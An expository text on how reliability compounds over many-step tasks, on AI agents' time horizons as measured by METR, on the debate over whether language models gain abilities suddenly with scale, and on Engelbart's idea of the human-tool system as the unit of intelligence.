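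The mathematician John von Neumann proposed a related threshold in lectures of the late 1940s. A machine tool normally makes things simpler than itself, but he argued that above some level of complexity, which he did not quantify, a machine could make others as complex as itself or more so. His design had a builder that follows instructions, a copier that duplicates them, a controller that runs the two in turn, and instructions describing all three. The builder makes a new builder, copier and controller, and the copier gives them their own copy of the instructions. Without the copier, the offspring would have no instructions and could not reproduce. If a description of an extra part is added to the instructions, every descendant will have that part, so complexity can grow. Living cells also both follow the instructions in their DNA and copy them for their descendants, though nobody knew the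 structure of DNA when von Neumann gave his lectures.

Even a complete machine of this type fails if it copies badly. Suppose its instructions run to 1,000 symbols, one wrong symbol is fatal, and each machine makes two copies before it wears out. If it copies each symbol with 99.9% accuracy, a whole copy is correct with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%, so each machine leaves 0.74 working offspring on average (k = 0.74) and the line dies out. Halving the error rate, to 0.05%, raises the probability to 61% and k to 1.21, so the line can grow.

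### Reliability over many steps

The same multiplication applies to any job in which every step has to be right. If a system gets each step right with probability p, it gets through n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length it completes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
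| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99% |

Each time the per-step failure rate falls to a tenth, the feasible job becomes about ten times as long. Improving from 99% to 99.9% turns a hundred-step job that usually fails into one that usually works, even though the gain on a test of single steps is less than one percentage point and looks like the end of progress. Success on a hundred-step job rises steeply but smoothly with p, so there is no critical value, and for longer jobs the steep rise comes at a higher p.

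The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that no error is corrected. Correcting errors changes the result most. If 1% of steps fail, and a checker catches nine in ten failures and has them redone correctly, the effective failure rate falls to 0.1%. The feasible length then rises from 69 steps to 693, even though the worker is no better.

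In theory, voting can do more than that. Three independent workers who each err 1% of the time produce a wrong majority in only about 0.03% of steps, which gives about 2,300 steps for three times the work. But voting also has a threshold. It makes results worse when each worker is right less than half the time. For example, three workers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time. The workers also have to make different mistakes, and three copies of one program may well make the same one.

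### How models do on long, easy jobs

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same formula and then tested how far language models depart from it. They chose a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, so that its length would be the only difficulty. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

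All but the two smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, the chance that the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made no errors fell below 50%. If its risk of error had been constant, its accuracy would have been about 95% per turn. Its first-turn accuracy was well above that, so the risk must have risen over successive turns.

Part of the reason was the length of the conversation. To find out whether the models' own mistakes also mattered, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors a model's earlier answers contained, the worse it did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest it happens because a network trained to continue a text plausibly will continue an error-filled one with more errors. The largest models they tested did well with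 a long history of correct answers, but still did worse when the history was full of errors.

Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, which Sinha and colleagues call thinking models, didn't have this problem. In the Qwen3 family, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. Even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it. GPT-5 with thinking could add 2,176 with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the risk of error was the same for each number, those lengths correspond to a success rate per number of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. That difference would be very hard to detect in a short test, but it makes GPT-5's limit five times Claude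 Sonnet 4's. Taking a majority vote over several attempts only slightly increased the length of task a model could complete.

The models tested were from 2025, and a pocket calculator does the task perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well at it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. Still, the experiment shows that the steps of a long task can't all be treated alike, and that a mistake can do harm beyond the step it spoils.

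### Half-lives

Real jobs don't come in equal steps, so researchers measure a job's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR had people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, it fitted a curve of success rate against human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a simple rule fits these curves about as well as METR's own. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggests that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. Its time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day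 job. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two.

The rule also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to be dependable. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. That ratio is 25%, and its difference from the predicted 32% is within the noise. A 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

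People did not fit the rule. In METR's data, they succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took twelve hours. A constant risk of failure would predict only 0.4% at twelve hours, which is eight half-lives. Ord mistakenly gives the prediction as 6.25%, so the contrast is stronger than he thought. He suggested that people may be better at recovering from their mistakes, but also that mixing strong and weak workers in one curve could produce the same pattern.

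In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a task. Gus Hamilton had fitted a curve that lets the risk rise or fall, and for every model it appeared to fall. The choice of curve matters a great deal when an agent must be dependable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, constant risk implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while Hamilton's type of curve, with a parameter value typical of AI agents, implies less than forty seconds. Ord noted that METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, and he concluded that the true value is deeply uncertain.

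The falling risk may not be real either. Suppose an agent works on equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, and each hour it fails 10% of the easy tasks still running and 50% of the hard ones. In the first hour it fails 30% overall. By the ninth hour it has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most of those still running are easy and the overall risk is down to about 10% an hour, even though the risk for each kind of task hasn't changed. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of the types METR and Hamilton use can rule out a risk that rises within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence of a falling risk and, for the five leading models in the older of two data releases, some evidence of a rising one. All of this rests on assumptions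 that the data can't verify, and in the newer release the result depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

### METR's time horizons

Horizons grew about 200-fold in the three years from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (METR's figure before rounding is 3.5), 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

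If the risk were constant, that increase would mean success per human-minute rose from 82% to 99.9%. The second figure isn't reliable as a literal estimate, but it shows that an increase from minutes to most of a day doesn't by itself require any new ability.

The recent values are very imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and few were left to show the upper limit of its abilities. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

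A horizon is also easy to misread. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI agent works on it, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, and someone who knew the code would need less time. Unlike most work, the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to this artificiality and to the small, unrepresentative group of people behind the human times. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is not a measure of reliability, and he suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools and checks around the models. If he is right about the checks, the formula for error correction would predict large gains from them.

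The time humans need for a task is an uneven measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady line on METR's chart can hide large differences in how much models had to improve from one stretch to the next.

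In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that on OpenAI's internal research work, the length of task done with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Both reports suggest that as models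 manage longer checkable tasks, the length of ordinary work they can do doesn't rise in fixed proportion.

### From minutes to days

A system that handles days of work may differ in kind from one that handles minutes, depending on the job and on which of the earlier tests one applies.

Whether more copies of a model can extend its reach from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take days depends on whether someone can divide the work and check each piece. A twelve-hour task contains about 206 stretches of 3.5 minutes. If GPT-4 has a constant 50% chance of getting through each stretch, it would complete the whole task with probability 0.5^206, so one success would take around 10^62 attempts, more than any number of copies could make. But if someone splits the task into those 206 stretches and can reliably tell after each one whether it was done properly, each stretch takes two attempts on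 average, and GPT-4 finishes after about 412.

METR deliberately doesn't count the jobs that are easiest to divide as long tasks. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. On such work, running more copies of an AI can't easily replace a longer time horizon.

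The calculation also overstates GPT-4's ability, because it treats every failure as a slip that might not happen next time. METR reports that on tasks of about the length of GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every failure were a slip, a second attempt would raise the success rate from 50% to 75%. With the split METR reports, and even odds on the mixed tasks, a second attempt raises it only to 58%, and no number of attempts raises it above 67%. On the tasks it always fails, the model lacks something that repetition doesn't supply. A longer horizon may reflect models gaining what they lacked as well as making fewer slips, and the headline figure doesn't separate the two.

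The horizon has no critical value. A job becomes feasible when the horizon, measured at the success rate the job's owner needs, exceeds the job's length. Because jobs vary in length and required success rate, the number of feasible jobs should grow gradually, even if each owner experiences a sudden change.

Agents would meet the test of new concepts if they began to find and repair their own errors well enough that their performance no longer declined over a long task. As in the chain reaction, the outcome depends on whether k, here the average number of new faults each repair introduces, is above or below 1. If a program starts with ten faults, the agent needs 20 repairs on average at k = 0.5 and 100 at k = 0.9. At k = 1.1 the expected number of faults grows with every repair, so giving the agent more time makes the program worse. Two agents on either side of k = 1 could look nearly identical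 on short tasks, where there is little to repair, yet only the one below 1 could be expected to finish a long project. A time horizon alone doesn't reveal k. The closest thing to direct evidence is the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, in which earlier errors led to new ones in ordinary models but not in thinking models. Making the models larger had not stopped the errors from spreading.

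## Do AI models gain abilities suddenly as they grow?

In 2022, researchers reported that language models could gain entirely new abilities without warning, just by getting larger. Those models are long obsolete, but the debate the reports started applies to any test of a growing system.

### Three-digit addition

The best-known case involves GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how well these models added three-digit numbers. Those with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Gopher, a family from DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Every Gopher model with fewer than 6 billion weights scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%,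 and the one with 280 billion weights scored 60%.

Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a chart, the score stays near chance up to some critical size and then rises well above chance, so nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the trend from smaller models.

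One example is a test called Word in Context, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be at fault and a different one might work. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same general design and 540 billion weights, so scaling up was enough.

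Abilities also depend on things other than size. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than guessing, while two older models more than twice its size did not. They suspect that better training data and details of the design made the difference. So an ability does not appear at one fixed size, and later models often need fewer weights for it than earlier ones did.

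### How a scoring rule can make a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their starting point is a model's loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on it, and at 90% the loss is 0.11. As models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of weights N:

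loss = (N/c)^(−a), so p = e^(−loss),

where a and c are positive constants and p is the chance of getting one token right. Nothing in this jumps. But if an answer has n tokens and the tester accepts only a perfect answer, the score is about pⁿ, as for a job of n steps.

Take answers of ten digits, and treat each digit as one token:

| Accuracy per digit | Wrong digits per answer, on average | Answers with all ten digits right |
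|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

A tester who counts wrong digits sees steady progress down the middle column, while one who accepts only perfect answers sees almost none until the model gets about 80% of digits right. A short test sharpens the contrast, because a model that gets 60% of digits right will more often than not answer none of a hundred questions perfectly, and so score zero even though its true success rate is above zero.

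Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3 models of four sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct each answer. By that measure, the models improved steadily with size. When the researchers generated many more test questions, even the strict score was above chance for the smallest model and rose smoothly with size.

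They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. Of its 39 preferred scoring rules, at most five showed any jumps. On a list of jumps Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% occurred under two rules, one that requires an exact match and one that marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong. A few results should also look like jumps by chance, because BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million).

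Schaeffer and colleagues also produced sudden jumps in ability on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff they had picked, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This proves that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created all the published ones. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

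The formula explains only part of the jump in three-digit addition. If the answer has three digits and errors are independent, a score of 8% means about 43% accuracy per digit, and a score of 80% means about 93%. That is still a big improvement, but the second model is more than 13 times as large as the first, and with no model in between, the chart can't show whether accuracy rose steeply or steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues list such gaps between model sizes as another source of false jumps.

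### When only a perfect answer is of use

Wei replied that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* The article illustrates the opposing view with the sum 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. Being close helps someone estimating a bill, but someone copying down a phone number needs every digit to be right.

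Suppose a firm uses a program to read ten-digit account numbers from scanned invoices and pays a thousand of them. If the program reads each digit with 50% accuracy, about one payment reaches the right account. At 90%, about 349 do. Requiring all ten digits to be right is a fair way to score the program here, because it counts the payments that arrive. Schaeffer and colleagues and Wei can both be right about this case, since the program's capability has improved gradually, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, and its effect has jumped, as Wei would predict.

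The effect the firm cares about may come later still. If the firm can tolerate only one misdirected payment in a hundred, it needs about 99.9% accuracy per digit. It would have no use for the program at 90%, but might adopt it within a month of the last small improvement. The firm can start much earlier if the bank can detect and return invalid numbers. If each reading is independent, getting a correct number then takes about three readings at 90% accuracy per digit and about a thousand at 50%.

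In the Quanta Magazine article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li also objects that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to tell in advance which scoring rules will show a sudden improvement or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. For account numbers, this can be answered, because anyone who knows the trend per digit and the number of digits can calculate the strict score. The same calculation doesn't work for a legal argument or a mathematical proof, because nobody knows how many equivalents of digits it contains.

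### Jumps that survive a gentler score

Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta that some jumps in ability remain even when a task has only one step or researchers use a continuous score. Multiple-choice exams are a good way to test this, because each answer is a single letter rather than a long string of digits.

Multiple-choice tests marked right or wrong have a cutoff. On a question with two options, a model scores nothing if it gives the correct option a probability of 49%, and full marks if it gives it 51%. If a small model gives the two options nearly equal probabilities on every question, a slight shift in those probabilities can change its marks on many questions at once. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models vanished when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the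 correct answer.

Du and colleagues got a different result in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They tested models throughout training on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval, and scored them by accuracy, by the probability of the correct choice and by the Brier score. All three scores began to improve markedly only once the model's loss on its training text had fallen below a certain value. They propose defining an emergent ability as one that models have only when their loss is low enough. That could also account for the 62-billion-weight PaLM, since a smaller model with better training can have the lower loss. However, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the link between loss and abilities can break down when the test material is unlike the training text.

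A tipping point like this can start a gradual change rather than a leap. The giant group in a telephone network also starts at a definite threshold and then grows steadily from nothing. Using a continuous score can remove a false leap from the curve and still leave a real bend, so the two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them.

Some thresholds in size are certain because they follow from how networks are built. A network processes its input one layer at a time, and *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that needs a minimum number of layers at each level of difficulty. Below that number, no amount of training helps. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage claim. The result does refute the idea that every jump comes from scoring, but Schaeffer and colleagues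 didn't claim that, and the task is artificial. Nobody has shown that small models failed at three-digit addition because they had too few layers.

### What changes inside a model

The clearest evidence of abrupt change comes from examining the internals of a single network as it trains. Because this work doesn't compare networks of different sizes, it is more direct evidence about sudden learning in general than about what happens as models grow.

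*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Some of these, called induction heads, continue repeated sequences. If "Mrs Okafor" appears early in a letter and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each word a record of the word before it. The induction head finds the word whose record matches "Mrs", which is "Okafor", and copies it.

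These heads formed during a short stretch early in training, when the models also gained most of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this learning as how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The change also appeared as a bump in the training loss, which is a continuous measure, so a cutoff in the scoring did not produce it. When the researchers changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the gain in in-context learning shifted with them. When they switched the heads off in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models, they had only correlational evidence.

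*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the same change more cleanly in a smaller experiment. A network had to label an item using examples it had just seen. It first learned to choose at random between the two labels in those examples. Then its loss suddenly dropped almost to zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%, just as the induction heads formed.

So something real can change quickly inside a model. But Olsson and colleagues saw this change in models of every size with more than one layer. It can explain why a model improves abruptly during training and why a two-layer model can do things a one-layer model can't, but not why the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights learned to add when the version with 6 billion didn't.

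### The slow progress beneath a sudden jump

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on arithmetic could memorise their training examples, keep failing on every new example for a long time, and then quite suddenly get the new ones right. They called this grokking, and this abrupt change too turned out to have a gradual one beneath it.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network was doing. They trained it to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 comes to 7, using 30% of all pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about the 10,000th pass through the data, then rose to nearly 100%.

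The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For two numbers a and b and a frequency w, it uses the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency w, some wrong answers might score almost as high, so the network adds up the results for five frequencies. If all five count equally, the correct answer totals 5, while the number next to it totals about −2.

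When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, but when they removed everything else, it did slightly better than the intact network. This result comes much closer than any test score to the short internal description that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Berti and colleagues adopt the same standard and point out that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against it.

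Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues look for it earlier in training. They measured the network's performance using only the five frequencies and its performance with those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily while accuracy on new pairs was still low. The network first memorised answers, then built the clock mechanism alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers because the training procedure constantly shrinks weights. Accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly in that last phase, after the network had learned the method.

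These measurements would be very useful for forecasting if researchers could take them before an ability appeared. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. They can't do this for an ability no model yet has, because there is no finished mechanism to study.

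The underlying progress may not be gradual. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, departed from their earlier trends at the same point. Because the measures are continuous, this is a reason to take the change seriously. The evidence would be stronger if the measures were less closely related, since a model that begins to produce longer words will usually change its vocabulary too.

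### Luck in training

Both sides of the dispute mostly relied on charts with one model at each size. But training involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples come in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a somewhat different model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks hundreds of times with different seeds to see how much difference the seed made.

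In one task, networks practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some networks nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size, but a chart of the most common result at each size still jumped at the point where successful networks began to outnumber failing ones.

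Suppose a laboratory trains one model at each of five increasing sizes, and their chances of acquiring an ability are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In 57% of cases, it will see one clean jump from models that all fail to models that all succeed. The jump may come at the second, third, fourth or fifth model, and the laboratory will be tempted to call that size the threshold. In 41% of cases, the ability will appear in one model and vanish in a larger one. A chart of these results won't show that the chance of acquiring the ability rises steadily by 20 percentage points from each size to the next.

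Zhao and colleagues found that the two groups stayed separate even with a continuous score, so the scoring cutoff hadn't created them. This result goes against the mirage account, but also against the idea that a jump marks the size at which an ability becomes possible. When they varied depth in the addition task, they found a real threshold at three layers, where successful networks suddenly began to appear. Most networks of that size still failed, and the typical result jumped only at greater depth.

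Training large language models hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers took a small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its final layers to random values and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU exam questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10%, one group scored near zero and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the models did about as well as guessing or better.

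The models that scored near zero hadn't learned to answer with one of the listed options. Zhao and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute the jumps on this exam to the same cause. If they are right, part of what looked like a sudden gain in knowledge in 2022 was models learning to answer in a multiple-choice format. The tipping points that Du and colleagues found may have a similar explanation, since both of their exams were multiple-choice. The models would still have changed, but by less than the scores suggest.

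The experiment used toy tasks and partly rebuilt models, and nobody has repeated it with full training runs at the largest sizes. Researchers still dispute whether emergent abilities appear suddenly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the question as open.

### A steady index and a sudden success

The same puzzle appears in current results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen fairly steadily, by about 15 points a year since April 2024 according to Epoch's undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and by 14 points a year since September 2024 according to its data insight of September 2026.

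By contrast, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The first score dates from the set's release in July 2025, and the second is from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second on 43, after a revision that Epoch describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). The revision dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a faulty answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Still, errors in the old set can hardly account for a rise from a few problems to nearly all.

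Ganguli and colleagues compare this sort of contrast to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a season's average. The comparison fits the unpredictability, but warm weather can turn cold again, while a solved benchmark usually stays solved. A class of children learning to swim is a closer comparison, because each child may learn in an afternoon while the number of swimmers grows steadily all summer. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) makes a similar point about models, that an average can look smooth because a network is acquiring several new capabilities at once.

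A single test can also rise quickly without any sudden change in the model, if its problems are of similar difficulty. Suppose that each point on the index multiplies the odds of solving a typical Tier 4 problem by the same factor. The odds went from 1 to 19 against (5%) to about 41 to 1 in favour (97.6%). At 14 to 15 points a year, the index rises about 17 points in 14 months, so the factor is about 1.48. A steady rise in the index then gives these scores:

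| Months from July 2025 | Change in the index | Expected Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | −17 | 0.007% |
| −7 | −8.5 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 3.5 | +4.25 | 22% |
| 7 | +8.5 | 59% |
| 10.5 | +12.75 | 89% |
| 14 | +17 | 97.6% |

The index would have risen just as much in the 14 months before July 2025 as in the 14 months after, but the earlier rise would have barely changed scores on a test of 50 problems. The two endpoints determined the curve, so its fit to them shows only that the two records are compatible. Developers may also have trained their models especially hard on mathematics, in which case ability in that field rose faster than the index. Whether progress looks steady also depends partly on how Epoch chose the scale. A point on the index has no natural size, so stretching the upper part of the scale would make the same progress look like an acceleration.

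The index alone does not show when models will do well on a particular test. Someone who followed it in early 2025 could have expected models to solve hard mathematics problems eventually, but to predict when, they would also have needed to know where Tier 4 lay on the scale. An error of five points in that estimate moves the predicted date by about four months, and near the middle of the curve, models go from solving a fifth of the problems to well over half in that time.

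Better measurements can give some warning before an ability appears. One method is to ask a model the same kind of question thousands of times. A success rate of 0.2% will usually produce no successes in 50 attempts but about ten in 5,000, and a rise from 0.02% to 0.2% shows that the model is already improving. Another method is to give a smaller model extra training on the task. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Snell and colleagues that this can bring out an ability at a smaller scale than usual. Neither method works for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues observe that people can ask a language model for almost anything, so whole areas of competence, including harmful ones, may stay unknown until somebody happens to type the right request.

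## Where does the AI end and the human-AI whole begin?

If a model's ability stays hidden until somebody types the right request, does the ability belong to the model alone? The question is older than language models. Around 1960, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, was working out how computers could help people solve hard problems. He decided that it was a mistake to study the person and the machine separately.

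### Engelbart's unit

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, starts from the observation that any educated adult already has a great deal of help. Drawing up a budget, for example, takes paper and filing cabinets, words such as "deficit", procedures such as long division, and years of practice with all of them. Engelbart calls these artifacts, language, methodology and training. His unit of analysis is a "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained" (H-LAM/T). The human-AI whole is the same unit with an AI among the artifacts, and often with more than one person.

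Engelbart sorts the unit's processes into three classes. Explicit-human processes happen entirely inside a person, explicit-artifact processes run in a tool without human intervention, and composite processes combine the two. A person can plan and compose a one-paragraph memo in her head, so only the typing and distribution are composite. For a long memo she needs notes and successive drafts, so even the planning is composite. Somebody also has to decide which step comes next, an ability he calls the executive capability. In his memo example this is the writer's job, but an AI agent that plans its own steps takes over part of it.

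Engelbart then asks where the intelligence of such a unit is. He uses the example of a computer, working down from its program to its basic commands, circuits and transistors, and doesn't find the intelligence at any level. He concludes that intelligence depends on how the parts are organised.

This changed Engelbart's mind about the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he had first heard as a joke and credits to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby had argued in the 1950s that solving a problem is largely a matter of selection. Someone who can recognise a good answer but can't find one could build a machine that generates candidates and keeps those that pass the test. The machine would then select better than its designer. Engelbart had rejected the phrase because he didn't expect to make anyone cleverer, but he accepted it once he could say what became more intelligent: "What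 possesses the amplified intelligence is the resulting H-LAM/T system." The person's native intelligence stays the same, and the language, tools and methods are the amplifier. Ashby's machine, by contrast, could select by itself once somebody had built it.

Engelbart called what organisation adds "synergism", which his dictionary defined as a joint effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. Almost any useful tool meets that definition. A typewriter alone writes no memos, so if a person writes more with one than without, the pair outperforms the person alone, the better of the two working separately, and the sum of their separate outputs. These three comparisons can give different answers only when the tool can do the job alone, as many AI systems now can.

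Two years before Engelbart's report, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had drawn the line differently in "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to do that part while people set the goals and judged the results. He compared the partnership to a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, which need each other but remain two organisms. He expected the partnership to end when machines could do the thinking alone, which he said might take 10 years or 500.

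It makes sense to ask what each of Licklider's partners contributes and what happens when one leaves. Those questions are harder to apply to Engelbart's unit, because people's methods and vocabulary change along with their tools. Someone who has written on a computer for twenty years doesn't go back to being a good pen-and-paper writer when the computer breaks.

### The writing machine and the brick

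Engelbart imagines a writing machine to show how a small improvement can change everything around it. The machine is a fast electric typewriter with a pencil-shaped reader on a wire. When the writer sweeps the reader over a line of old typescript, the machine retypes it. The machine only speeds up copying, which any typist could already do by hand.

With faster copying, the writer can compose in a new way, putting down thoughts in any order, reading them through and quickly assembling a second draft from the best pieces. Because notes are easier to update, she can also keep more elaborate files, and with them take on more complicated work. In Engelbart's terms, the change spreads up through a hierarchy of skills. It can also spread down, when a new high-level skill creates a use for a simpler one. In the pharmacy, both people could always speak in short sentences and write numbers down, but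 these habits became useful between them only when the program was fast enough for conversation. Engelbart's group soon had a real computer-based text-editing system to work with, which Engelbart (1965) describes in a second *Augmenting Human Intellect* report.

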